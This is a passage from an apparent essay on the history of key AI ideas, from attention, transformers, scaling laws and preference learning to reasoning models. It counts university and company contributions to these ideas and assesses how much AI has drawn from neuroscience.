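- the keys: (2, 0, 1, 0) for "Ann", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "hurt" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "herself"
- the dot products: 2×2 + 2×1 = 6 for "Ann", 0 for "hurt" and 2 for "herself"
- the scores after division by √4: 3, 0 and 1
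- their exponentials: 20.09, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 23.80
- the weights: 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114

If the values are (10, 0) for "Ann", (0, 10) for "hurt" and (5, 5) for "herself", the weighted average is (9.0, 1.0). The new representation of "herself" is therefore mostly information about Ann. The network does the same for the other two words in parallel, which makes nine scores in all. In models that predict the next word, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

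Dividing by √d keeps the network trainable. Without it, the scores would be 6, 0 and 2, and "Ann" would get a weight of 0.980. The slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), so it would fall from 0.13 to 0.02, shrinking the gradients that backpropagation uses to train the network. Longer queries and keys make this worse because, if their numbers are random with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. Dividing by √d brings that variance back to 1.

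Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence and convolution. Besides the division by √d, they added eight "heads", attention calculations that run side by side with different learned weights. With a single head, the model scored 0.9 BLEU points below the best setting. Attention takes no account of word order, so they also added sine and cosine values to each word's representation to mark its position. Position values that the network learned worked about as well. They took much of the rest from earlier work, including the encoder and decoder, dropout from Toronto, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and which Microsoft researchers had made popular in 2015.

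According to a note in the paper, Uszkoreit proposed the central change, Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling, the multiple attention heads and the position signal, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. All eight authors did the work at Google, including Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto student.

The transformer translated better than earlier systems with a fraction of the training computation. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics cards, or 672 card-hours, less than three times what the Montreal model had used (though on faster cards). A well-equipped university group could have done that run. But the 672 hours don't include the "countless" variants the team tried, and Google also had people who had just built a translation system for the public. Google's advantage in 2017 probably came more from its people and their freedom to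 experiment than from the size of any one computation.

### Pre-training on ordinary text

Generative pre-training means training a network to predict text and then adapting it to other tasks. Dai and Le proposed this at Google in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), using LSTMs. They trained a network on unlabelled text, then used its weights as the starting point for training on a labelled task. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, pre-training on next-word prediction cut the error from 13.5% to 7.6%. Pre-training the network to reproduce its input cut it to 7.2%.

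The method didn't catch on immediately. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) noted that unsupervised learning "has not been widely used to improve supervised training". In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder argued that the idea was sound but that researchers didn't know how to adapt the pre-trained network without erasing what it had learned. They adjusted the last layer first and changed earlier layers more gently. With 100 labelled reviews, their pre-trained model matched one trained from scratch on ten times as many. Howard worked at the small research group fast.ai and the University of San Francisco, and Ruder at a university institute in Galway and a Dublin startup, Aylien.

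A few months later, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained this model, the first GPT, on more than 7,000 unpublished books, and it set records on 9 of 12 language tasks. They named the Google and fast.ai papers as the closest earlier work. Google released its own pre-trained transformer, BERT, the same year and was using it in web search by 2019.

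OpenAI was still a non-profit when it published the first GPT and did not set up its for-profit arm until 2019. Liang and colleagues nevertheless list the GPT models as industry work, which shows how much a count of industry contributions can depend on one organisation's legal form.

### Scaling laws

In 1993, Bell Labs researchers fitted an early scaling law to predict from small samples how well a classifier would do on a full dataset. The modern version dates from 2017, when Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that error falls as a power law as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers can extend the line to predict the error of models they have not yet built. In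 2019, a group at MIT fitted the effects of model size and data together, in work that became part of *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the version that changed company strategy, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Nearly all of them were at OpenAI, though Jared Kaplan was also a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. They found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and compute increase, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, error is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so doubling the model's size reduces error by about 5%.

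They wrongly recommended using a compute budget to train very large models on relatively little text, so GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per weight. DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, which beat DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher using the same amount of compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier work was wrong because it extrapolated from the early part of training runs.

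*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and found that the correction had a flaw too, because one of its published formulas did not fit the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* still counts the main result as reproduced. The 20-to-1 rule minimises only the compute used for training. A small model trained on far more text takes less compute to run, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per weight.

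By 2023, OpenAI was using such formulas to plan its largest training runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L = aC^b + c, where L is error and C is compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. MIT stated the idea, but few universities could have paid to train the 400 models used to find OpenAI's mistake.

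### Learning from human preferences

Preference learning is used for goals that are easier to recognise than to define. People choose which of two results they like better, and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. A standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the main system to produce results that score highly.

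Two groups, one in Paris and one at German universities, presented methods for training AI from preferences at the same conference in 2011. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind convinced most researchers that the approach worked by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released to the public later that year.

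A group at Stanford University then simplified this method, which companies had made important. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses the fact that a reward can be calculated from the model that is ideal for it, using the ratio between the probability that model gives each answer and the probability the model gave it before this training. Substituting that ratio into the formula above gives a simple error that backpropagation can minimise, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 in 2024, within about a year of its publication.

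### Diffusion models

The main idea behind image generators came from universities. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley borrowed from the physics of diffusion, in which a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is lost. Their method gradually adds random noise to an image and trains a network to reverse the process. A noisy pixel has the value x = √a·x₀ + √(1 − a)·ε, where x₀ is the original value, ε is the noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as noise is added. With a = 0.25, x₀ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the noisy value is 0.4 + 0.173 = 0.573. A network that predicts ε correctly can recover the original value as (0.573 − 0.173)/0.5 = 0.8. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

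Early diffusion models produced poor pictures, and rival methods got most of the attention for five years. Work at Stanford in 2019 and at Berkeley in 2020 improved the pictures enough to persuade other researchers. The Berkeley team used chips that Google lent to academics. In 2022, OpenAI, Google and the startup Stability AI launched large image generators based on diffusion. Stability AI's generator, Stable Diffusion, relied on research from a university group in Munich.

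### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a hard problem may need more steps than one token allows. If the model writes out intermediate results, it can do more calculation and refer back to what it has written. In 2017, DeepMind researchers, one of them also at Oxford, trained a network to write explanations before answering algebra problems. In 2020, hobbyists using GPT-3 noticed that it did better at arithmetic if they made it show its working. The persuasive result came in January 2022, when Google researchers raised their largest model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt.

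The next idea was to train models on their own reasoning, rewarding them when the final answer is right. In 2022 a mainly Stanford group published an early form called STaR, in which a model attempts problems and is trained on the solutions that reach the correct answer. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning and solved 74% of problems from a hard American mathematics contest, against 12% for its predecessor. OpenAI said that performance improved with more training and with more time to reason, but did not publish the algorithm.

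The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. It started with a pre-trained model and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. An early version, R1-Zero, received no worked solutions during this training, yet its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its reasoning also grew longer during training, without any instruction to do so.

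DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO replaces it with the group average.

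Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar approach in the same week. Both companies already knew from o1 that something of the kind worked, which makes this a less clear example of Merton's multiple discoveries. In its report, DeepSeek credits OpenAI with first showing the gains from longer reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely o1's method resembles DeepSeek's, or whether it came from a published idea such as STaR.

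DeepSeek's other methods combine borrowed and original parts. Its V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because a learned switch sends the token to a few of many small "expert" networks. Researchers at MIT and Toronto proposed this design, called a mixture of experts, in 1991, and Shazeer's group at Google scaled it up in 2017. DeepSeek's more original contribution is multi-head latent attention (2024). A transformer normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token while it writes. DeepSeek's version stores one compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from that list, which cut this memory by 93% compared with the company's previous model. Moonshot has since used the same design.

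### University ideas and the transformer's main cost

Attention compares every word with every other, so a text of 10,000 words needs 100 million scores per head. Moving these scores in and out of a graphics chip's slower memory takes much of the time. FlashAttention, which a mainly Stanford group published in 2022, computes the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory and keeps running totals for the softmax. Researchers at Nvidia and Google had already published parts of this method. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build neural networks, has included FlashAttention since 2023. FlashAttention produces the same result faster, so it is an engineering advance rather than a conceptual one. It is a counterexample to the notion that universities supply ideas and companies do the engineering.

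State-space models are a more radical proposal, also mainly from universities. Stanford researchers published an influential version in 2021, and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton followed it with Mamba in 2023. The model keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each new word: h(now) = A·h(before) + B·x, where x is the new word and A and B are tables of weights. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the work, whereas attention needs four times as many scores. But a fixed-size summary has to hold everything, which is the bottleneck that attention removed in 2014, so these models are weaker at retrieving exact details from far back.

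State-space models have not displaced the transformer, but companies have combined the two. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, use state-space or closely related layers for most of the network and keep some attention layers. It is not public whether the leading closed models contain anything similar.

### Ideas from 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies that release their models' weights have documented many recent ideas. In 2025 DeepSeek introduced a form of attention that uses a quick-to-compute preliminary score to select about 2,000 earlier tokens, then runs the full calculation only on those. Luong and colleagues had restricted attention to part of the text ten years earlier, but with a fixed window. Moonshot trained its trillion-weight Kimi K2 in 2025 with a modified form of Muon, a rule for updating weights that Keller Jordan and several collaborators had published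 in a blog post the year before. Around the start of 2026 DeepSeek published a more stable version of "hyper-connections", a replacement for the transformer's skip connections that ByteDance researchers had proposed in 2024. It is too early to know which of these ideas later work will depend on.

The leading American models are much less well documented. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, from models that reasoned in ordinary language, but neither company described its training in enough detail for others to repeat it. Nobody outside the companies can date or attribute any conceptual advances in these models, so the count below leaves them out.

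### Counting the ideas by stage

The table gives the three stages for the nine ideas.

| Idea | First statement | Working demonstration | Adoption at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2014, Montreal and Bremen | 2014, same paper | 2016, Google |
| Transformer | 2017, Google | 2017, same paper | 2018–20, Google and OpenAI |
| Generative pre-training | 2015, Google | 2018, OpenAI (then a non-profit), after fast.ai and Galway | 2019–20, Google and OpenAI |
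| Scaling laws | 1993, Bell Labs; modern form 2017, Baidu | 2020, OpenAI | 2020–23, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Preference learning | 2011, Paris and German universities | 2017, OpenAI (then a non-profit) and DeepMind | 2022, OpenAI |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2023, Stanford | 2023, same paper | 2024, Meta |
| Diffusion models | 2015, Stanford and Berkeley | 2019–20, Stanford and Berkeley | 2022, OpenAI, Google and Stability AI |
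| Step-by-step reasoning | 2017, DeepMind | 2022, Google | 2022–24, OpenAI, Google and others |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2022, mainly Stanford | 2024, OpenAI (method unpublished); 2025, DeepSeek | 2024–25, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others |

If we credit each entry to the institution where most of its authors worked, universities made five of the nine first statements and companies made four. Companies produced four of the working demonstrations, universities produced three, and OpenAI produced two while it was a non-profit, one of them shared with DeepMind. If we count OpenAI as a company throughout, companies produced six. Companies were responsible for all nine cases of adoption at scale.

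Before 2013, universities produced six of seven first statements and six of seven demonstrations, and Bell Labs had a share in the remaining one of each. Companies already dominated adoption. The common account is right that something changed after 2012, and the biggest change was in who could produce a convincing demonstration. Companies also began to publish more of the first statements, but they did not take over that stage.

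These numbers are so small that excluding or reclassifying one idea can change the result. Preference learning dates from 2011, so a comparison starting in 2012 would exclude it and leave first statements tied at four each. If STaR is too different from o1 to count as its first statement, companies lead. The count also gives all nine ideas equal weight, although DPO refines one step of training and the transformer underlies almost everything else in the table.

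Lists of important papers tend to make the shift from universities to companies look larger than it was. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) names four contributions that reshaped the field: word2vec (a way of learning a list of numbers for each word), the transformer, large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The papers cited for them all come from Google or OpenAI. But a university group in Montreal had trained a neural network to learn such lists of numbers by 2003, and universities had published work on preference learning by 2011. If each contribution were credited to whoever published the idea first, two would go to universities and two to companies.

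The table itself favours companies in another way, because it has no row for university ideas that no company has taken up.

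## How much AI has taken from neuroscience

Many terms in the case histories above come from biology, including neurons, memory and attention. Supporters of NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to understand brains, think that AI took ideas as well as words from biology, and that studying the brain will lead to more. The case histories only partly support this view. Brain research gave AI its basic unit and several ideas to start from, but engineers usually had to work out the useful methods themselves, and they ignored biologists' findings when they developed one of the most successful.

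### The case for neuroscience

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) treats building general AI as a search through a vast number of possible designs, few of which are likely to work. The human brain is the only proof that any of them can. Studying it could suggest new algorithms and help researchers decide which existing ones deserve more effort, because a method the brain also uses is probably worth pursuing. The researchers, all at DeepMind, want to learn what the brain computes and by what algorithms, rather than copy it cell by cell. They are much less interested in how its tissue carries out those algorithms.

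"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" (2017) credits neuroscience with a part in convolutional networks, reinforcement learning, dropout, attention and experience replay (a way of reusing past experience in training). The paper defines neuroscience very broadly, as every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, including psychology. Most of the support for its account of reinforcement learning comes from psychology.

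A 2023 paper led by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, with Yoshua Bengio among its authors, called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) go further in *NeuroAI and Beyond*: "The major leaps in artificial intelligence (AI) share a common origin: neuroscience." They describe the artificial neuron, convolutional networks, attention and many other advances as specific insights that researchers took from specific findings about the brain. This is a much stronger claim than saying that neuroscience loosely inspired AI, and it can be checked against what the inventors knew and what they said they were doing.

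### What brains might still offer

The 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an earlier report on the workshop by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), covers similar ground. Zador and colleagues say that current AI uses too much energy and data, learns inflexibly, and copes badly with the physical world. They think larger models alone are unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

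A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Researchers at Google and Berkeley estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. Neither comparison is quite fair, because millions of people can use one trained model, and a child also learns by seeing and touching and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. In a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Zador looks to evolution and development for ways to learn from less data.

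The main proposal for saving energy is to compute only when something happens. In most artificial networks every unit calculates at every step, whereas a biological neuron sends a brief pulse, or spike, only now and then. Engineers have built cameras in which each pixel sends a signal only when brightness changes, and "neuromorphic" chips that imitate spiking neurons. These chips can use far less energy, but it isn't clear which biological details the saving depends on. Samuel Gershman, who studies the mind and brain at Harvard, once suggested that the university's new institute for natural and artificial intelligence limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, but the institute did not take up the idea.

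The second weakness is that most AI systems stop learning once training ends. Fellous and colleagues point out that language models have only two timescales, a long training period and then use, during which the weights stay fixed. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years, and appear to consolidate memories during sleep without losing many old ones. But a neural network trained on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned earlier.

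In 2017, DeepMind researchers published elastic weight consolidation, a method that helps a neural network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. Hassabis and colleagues compare it to the way some synapses (the connections between neurons) become harder to change after learning. While the network learns the new task, the method adds a penalty for each weight, ½F(w − w*)², where w* is the weight's value after the old task and F measures how much the old task depends on that weight. Moving a weight 0.5 away from w* adds a penalty of 0.5 if F is 4, but only 0.005 if F is 0.04. The network therefore does most of its new learning with weights that matter little for the old task. This is a clear example of a brain-inspired algorithm that works in experiments, but it has not become a standard part of large language models.

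The third proposal is to give AI a body. Zador and colleagues note that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. They want engineers to design a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did for animals. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store and release energy without instruction from the brain. Most robots, by contrast, are rigid, and separate teams build the hardware and the control system. Zador and colleagues also want machines to learn by predicting the results of their own actions. A language model has only seen the word "heavy" in text, whereas a child learns it after months of lifting things.

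Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But every agreed example also has cells and a metabolism, so the argument needs a further reason to single out the body. These papers are better at identifying problems than at showing that neuroscience is the quickest way to solve them. Animals prove that a solution exists, but an engineer might find a different one first. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may well continue to bring gains, and present their programme as a source of designs for when the gains stop.

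### Convolutional networks

The best-known success story begins with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. In 1959 they described cells that respond to light in one small region of the visual field. Light in the centre of the region might excite a cell while light on either side inhibits it, so many of these "simple" cells respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. In 1962 they described "complex" cells, which also respond to a particular angle but over a range of positions, and suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple ones.

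Kunihiko Fukushima turned this picture into a network, the neocognitron, in 1980. In it, layers that detect features alternate with layers that still respond when a feature shifts slightly, and later layers detect combinations of earlier features. Fukushima worked for NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which few people would think to include in a comparison of universities and technology companies. In 1989, LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network of this general type with backpropagation.

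Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, re-examined the findings of the 1959 paper. Sharing one set of weights makes the units in a layer shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that differed a great deal. Some had long, narrow centres and others large ones, some had flanks of unequal size, and the regions ranged from 4° to 10° across. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye. Fukushima and later designers left these differences out.

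Some arithmetic shows how much this simplification matters. Take an image of 32 × 32 pixels and a layer of 28 × 28 units, the sizes in a digit reader that LeCun's group published in 1998:

- If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer needs 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 weights.
- If each unit sees only its own 5 × 5 patch, the layer needs 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights.
- If all the units share one set of weights for their patches, it needs 25.

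Limiting each unit to a patch, which follows the biology, reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 41. Sharing weights between units reduces it by a further factor of 784. (The real network used six filters, each with an added constant, for a total of 156 adjustable numbers.) Because of sharing, the network also no longer needs examples of each feature in every position. So the larger saving comes from weight sharing, which departs from what Hubel and Wiesel saw.

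Gershman may overstate the contradiction. He cites a 1974 paper in which Hubel and Wiesel found that the region each cell responds to gets larger away from the centre of gaze, so the cells are not identical copies. But that paper's title begins *Uniformity of monkey striate cortex*, and its main finding was that each millimetre of cortex also covers more of the visual field there, in about the same proportion. The machinery therefore seems much the same across the cortex, although the amount of the visual field it covers varies. A shared filter may be better described as a drastic simplification of this real pattern. Even so, nobody could have derived the simplification from the recordings. Someone had to notice that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, which engineers could know without studying the brain. The case supports the view that neuroscience inspired the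 idea, but not that it supplied the idea in finished form.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has to deal with rewards that arrive late. A chess player may lose because of a mistake made thirty moves earlier, and waiting for the result is a slow way to learn. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts each prediction towards the next one instead. Let V(s) be the reward that the system expects from situation s onwards. After moving to situation s′ and receiving reward r, it calculates an error:

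δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes V(s) by a small fraction of δ.

Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food, so V(light) = 0.8, and an experimenter sounds a new tone before the light and gives no food. With γ = 0.9, the error when the light comes on is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72. If the system corrects a tenth of each error, the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.072, although food has never followed it. A rule that learned only from the food itself would leave the tone's value at 0. When the light ends without food, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the light's value drops to 0.72. Real animals behave in a broadly similar way. They learn to respond to the tone, which psychologists call second-order conditioning, and the response fades if the food never returns.

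Hassabis and colleagues describe the development of TD methods as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning, and mention this effect in particular. The claim has considerable support. Richard Sutton had a degree in psychology, and his project with Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts drew on Air Force scientist Harry Klopf's theory that individual neurons seek rewards.

Gershman asks why, if the animal data were so informative, they did not produce the algorithm sooner. Sutton and Barto published a model of conditioning in 1981. In 1990 they published a better one that used TD learning, based on largely the same experiments. In between, they worked out what problem a learning machine has to solve, and Sutton set out the theory of TD methods in a 1988 paper from GTE Laboratories, a telephone company's research arm. Understanding the engineering problem improved their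 model of animal learning. An earlier relative of TD learning, Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM, owed nothing obvious to animals. The program, described in 1959, adjusted its score for a position towards its scores for later positions.

The timing shows that the conditioning experiments were not enough to produce the algorithm, but they may still have been necessary, since Sutton and Barto might never have worked on prediction without them. Gershman accepts that animal learning inspired TD methods, though "only in a fairly weak sense".

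Evidence from brain recordings came later still. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons, which Schultz had recorded in monkeys, resembled δ. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead of the juice, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come. In the formula, an unexpected reward of 1 gives an error of +1, a fully expected one gives 0, and an expected one that doesn't arrive gives −1.

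The link between dopamine and reinforcement learning is one of the best results of the exchange between the fields, but the idea went from computing to neuroscience. An earlier draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) listed dopamine among the insights taken from the brain, but also said that Sutton and Barto had "independently formalized the same signal". These claims contradict each other, and the October version dropped dopamine from the list. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026), which favours NeuroAI, also treats the dopamine link as a later convergence. It traces reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning sequences of decisions.

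### Experience replay, dropout and attention

In 2015 DeepMind published a network that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from pixels. It stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, because successive frames of a game are so alike that learning from them in order is unstable. In DeepMind's tests, the network averaged 317 points at Breakout with this technique, called experience replay, and 10 without it.

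Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of how the brain's memory systems work together "directly inspired" experience replay. In the theory they cite, the hippocampus records events quickly and then replays them so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. But Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s, before the classic paper on that theory appeared in 1995. Lin argued on practical grounds that using an experience once and then discarding it is wasteful, particularly if the experience is rare or hard to obtain. David Marr had proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories for later transfer, so the general idea already existed, but Lin's explanation doesn't depend on it.

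DeepMind's own account of the technique's origin also changed. In its first paper on the Atari network, in 2013, DeepMind credited Lin. In the 2015 version, published in *Nature*, it called the technique biologically inspired and cited research on the hippocampus alongside Lin. Neuroscience may have encouraged the team to revive an old method, and so contributed to the working demonstration, but Lin, a computer scientist, had first described the method to solve a computing problem.

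Writers link dropout, the random switching-off of units in training, to different features of the brain. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the irregular firing of neurons. In The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, Zador mentions neurons that occasionally misfire, while *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, on the same site, links it to synapses that fail to transmit. If a specific finding had led to dropout, these writers would presumably name the same one. The Toronto group that invented the method explained it mainly as a way to average many networks with little computation and to stop units from relying too much on particular partners. The biological comparison in its papers was with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well in many combinations. Hinton did connect dropout with the brain in a 2012 talk, but mostly to suggest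 that advances in machine learning could explain why neurons fire so randomly.

In AI, "attention" refers to different methods. Some image-recognition networks take a series of "glimpses" of a picture, choosing where to look next and ignoring the rest. DeepMind's 2014 version was explicitly inspired by human vision, which sees fine detail only at the centre of gaze. For this method, the claim by Hassabis and colleagues that attention drew on neuroscience is well supported.

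But the attention in language models descends from the Montreal translation system of the same year. Neither the paper that introduced that system nor the 2017 transformer paper cites any neuroscience. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how a language learner's eyes move back and forth between a text and its translation. That is perhaps a bit of psychology, but noticing it didn't require studying the brain.

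Neuroscience has only a weak claim to transformer attention, the idea at the centre of today's language models. Zador and colleagues say that it draws on the principle that the cortex must allocate limited processing resources selectively. But the calculation does nearly the opposite, since it scores every pair of words before weighting any of them, which takes more computation than ignoring most of the text would. The Transmitter's second essay adds that neuroscientists usually use "attention" to mean a change in processing that depends on expectation or deliberate control, and that multiplying the activity of one set of units by that of another, as the query-key calculation does, is hard to do with neurons. Grimaldi also denies that researchers derived transformer attention from brain circuits.

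### Agreement between brains and machines as a clue

Gershman proposes a more modest use for neuroscience. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a fairly good sign that the algorithm is on the right track, at least if the goal is human-like intelligence. He calls this convergence. Hassabis and colleagues made much the same argument in 2017, calling it validation, so the two sides disagree more about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI than about how it could help in the future.

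TD learning is the best example of convergence between AI and the brain. Schultz was not looking for δ, the algorithm's prediction error, when he made his recordings, so their match with the formula was more informative than other matches. Neuroscientists often borrow their theories from AI, and people who look for a particular algorithm in noisy data have a fair chance of finding something like it. Convergence is a useful sign that an algorithm is good only if neuroscientists find good algorithms in the brain more often than bad ones, and nobody has measured that. Gershman himself says that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The transformer succeeded without it, and Hopfield networks fell out of use even though many neuroscientists found them plausible as a model of memory.

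The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can find an algorithm by examining a brain. Zador and colleagues are optimistic because the instruments have improved. Researchers now have a complete map of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, probes that record from thousands of neurons at once, and ways to switch chosen cells on and off. Gershman replies, in effect, that measurements don't by themselves reveal the principle behind them. Neuroscience took information theory, Fourier analysis and the physics of magnets from other fields, and used them to make sense of data that would otherwise have meant little. The Transmitter's second essay notes that although the makers of ChatGPT know all its connections and weights, this has not given anyone an immediate or deep understanding of how it works. But a fly's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection for doing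 a lot with little energy, so its wiring might be informative in a way that ChatGPT's is not.

Backpropagation has given researchers a direct test of whether imitating the brain more closely helps. In the worked example earlier, the error reached the hidden units through the same weights, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, that carried their signals forward. Synapses generally work in one direction, so a real neuron has no obvious way to do this. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, surveys the alternatives. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random numbers, and the forward weights gradually adjust until those numbers carry useful information. Another method sends the error back using only the sign of each forward weight, here + and −, and has come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some tests. These results are impressive as evidence of how a brain might learn,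 but less exciting as a way to improve AI, because researchers have mostly been trying to get the more brain-like methods to match backpropagation, which Etter accepts is still the best method available.

Etter also admits to "a long history of unsuccessful attempts" to put neuroscience into AI, and suggests that they often failed because we understand so little about biology. That may be true, but no result could count against using neuroscience in AI if we credit neuroscience for the successes and blame the failures only on our limited knowledge of it.

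Critics often say that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* answers that the Wright brothers studied birds closely, and that AI researchers aim for human-level intelligence, whereas aircraft engineers don't aim for bird-level flight. The first point is good, but the second is less convincing because a machine can match what people do without doing it the same way. The analogy also doesn't address the hard part, which is knowing in advance that the shape of the wing matters and the feathers don't.

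### Citations between the two fields

Most of the available citation studies measure something slightly different from neuroscience's influence on AI, so counting citations may not avoid these arguments over individual ideas.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references in AI papers from 1950 onwards. Early papers cited philosophy, geography and art surprisingly often, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The project's web page, *evolution of AI*, reports a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". This fits the view that AI has moved away from the study of minds, but it doesn't measure AI's reliance on neuroscience specifically.

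In language processing, by contrast, psychology's influence on papers has risen steeply, along with that of mathematics, while the influence of linguistics has declined, according to *We are Who We Cite* (2023). The paper suggests that the growth in psychology probably reflects applications that deal with emotion, behaviour and well-being. If so, researchers are citing psychology for what they want a system to handle, and the citations are weak evidence of where its design came from.

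*The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) found that computer science articles had cited the journal *Cognitive Science* 429 times, while the journal had cited only 75 computer science articles. This suggests that ideas have flowed from the study of the mind into computing. But *Cognitive Science* is an interdisciplinary journal that has published plenty of AI research, including the main paper on the Boltzmann machine in 1985, so some of the 429 citations may be AI researchers citing other AI researchers.

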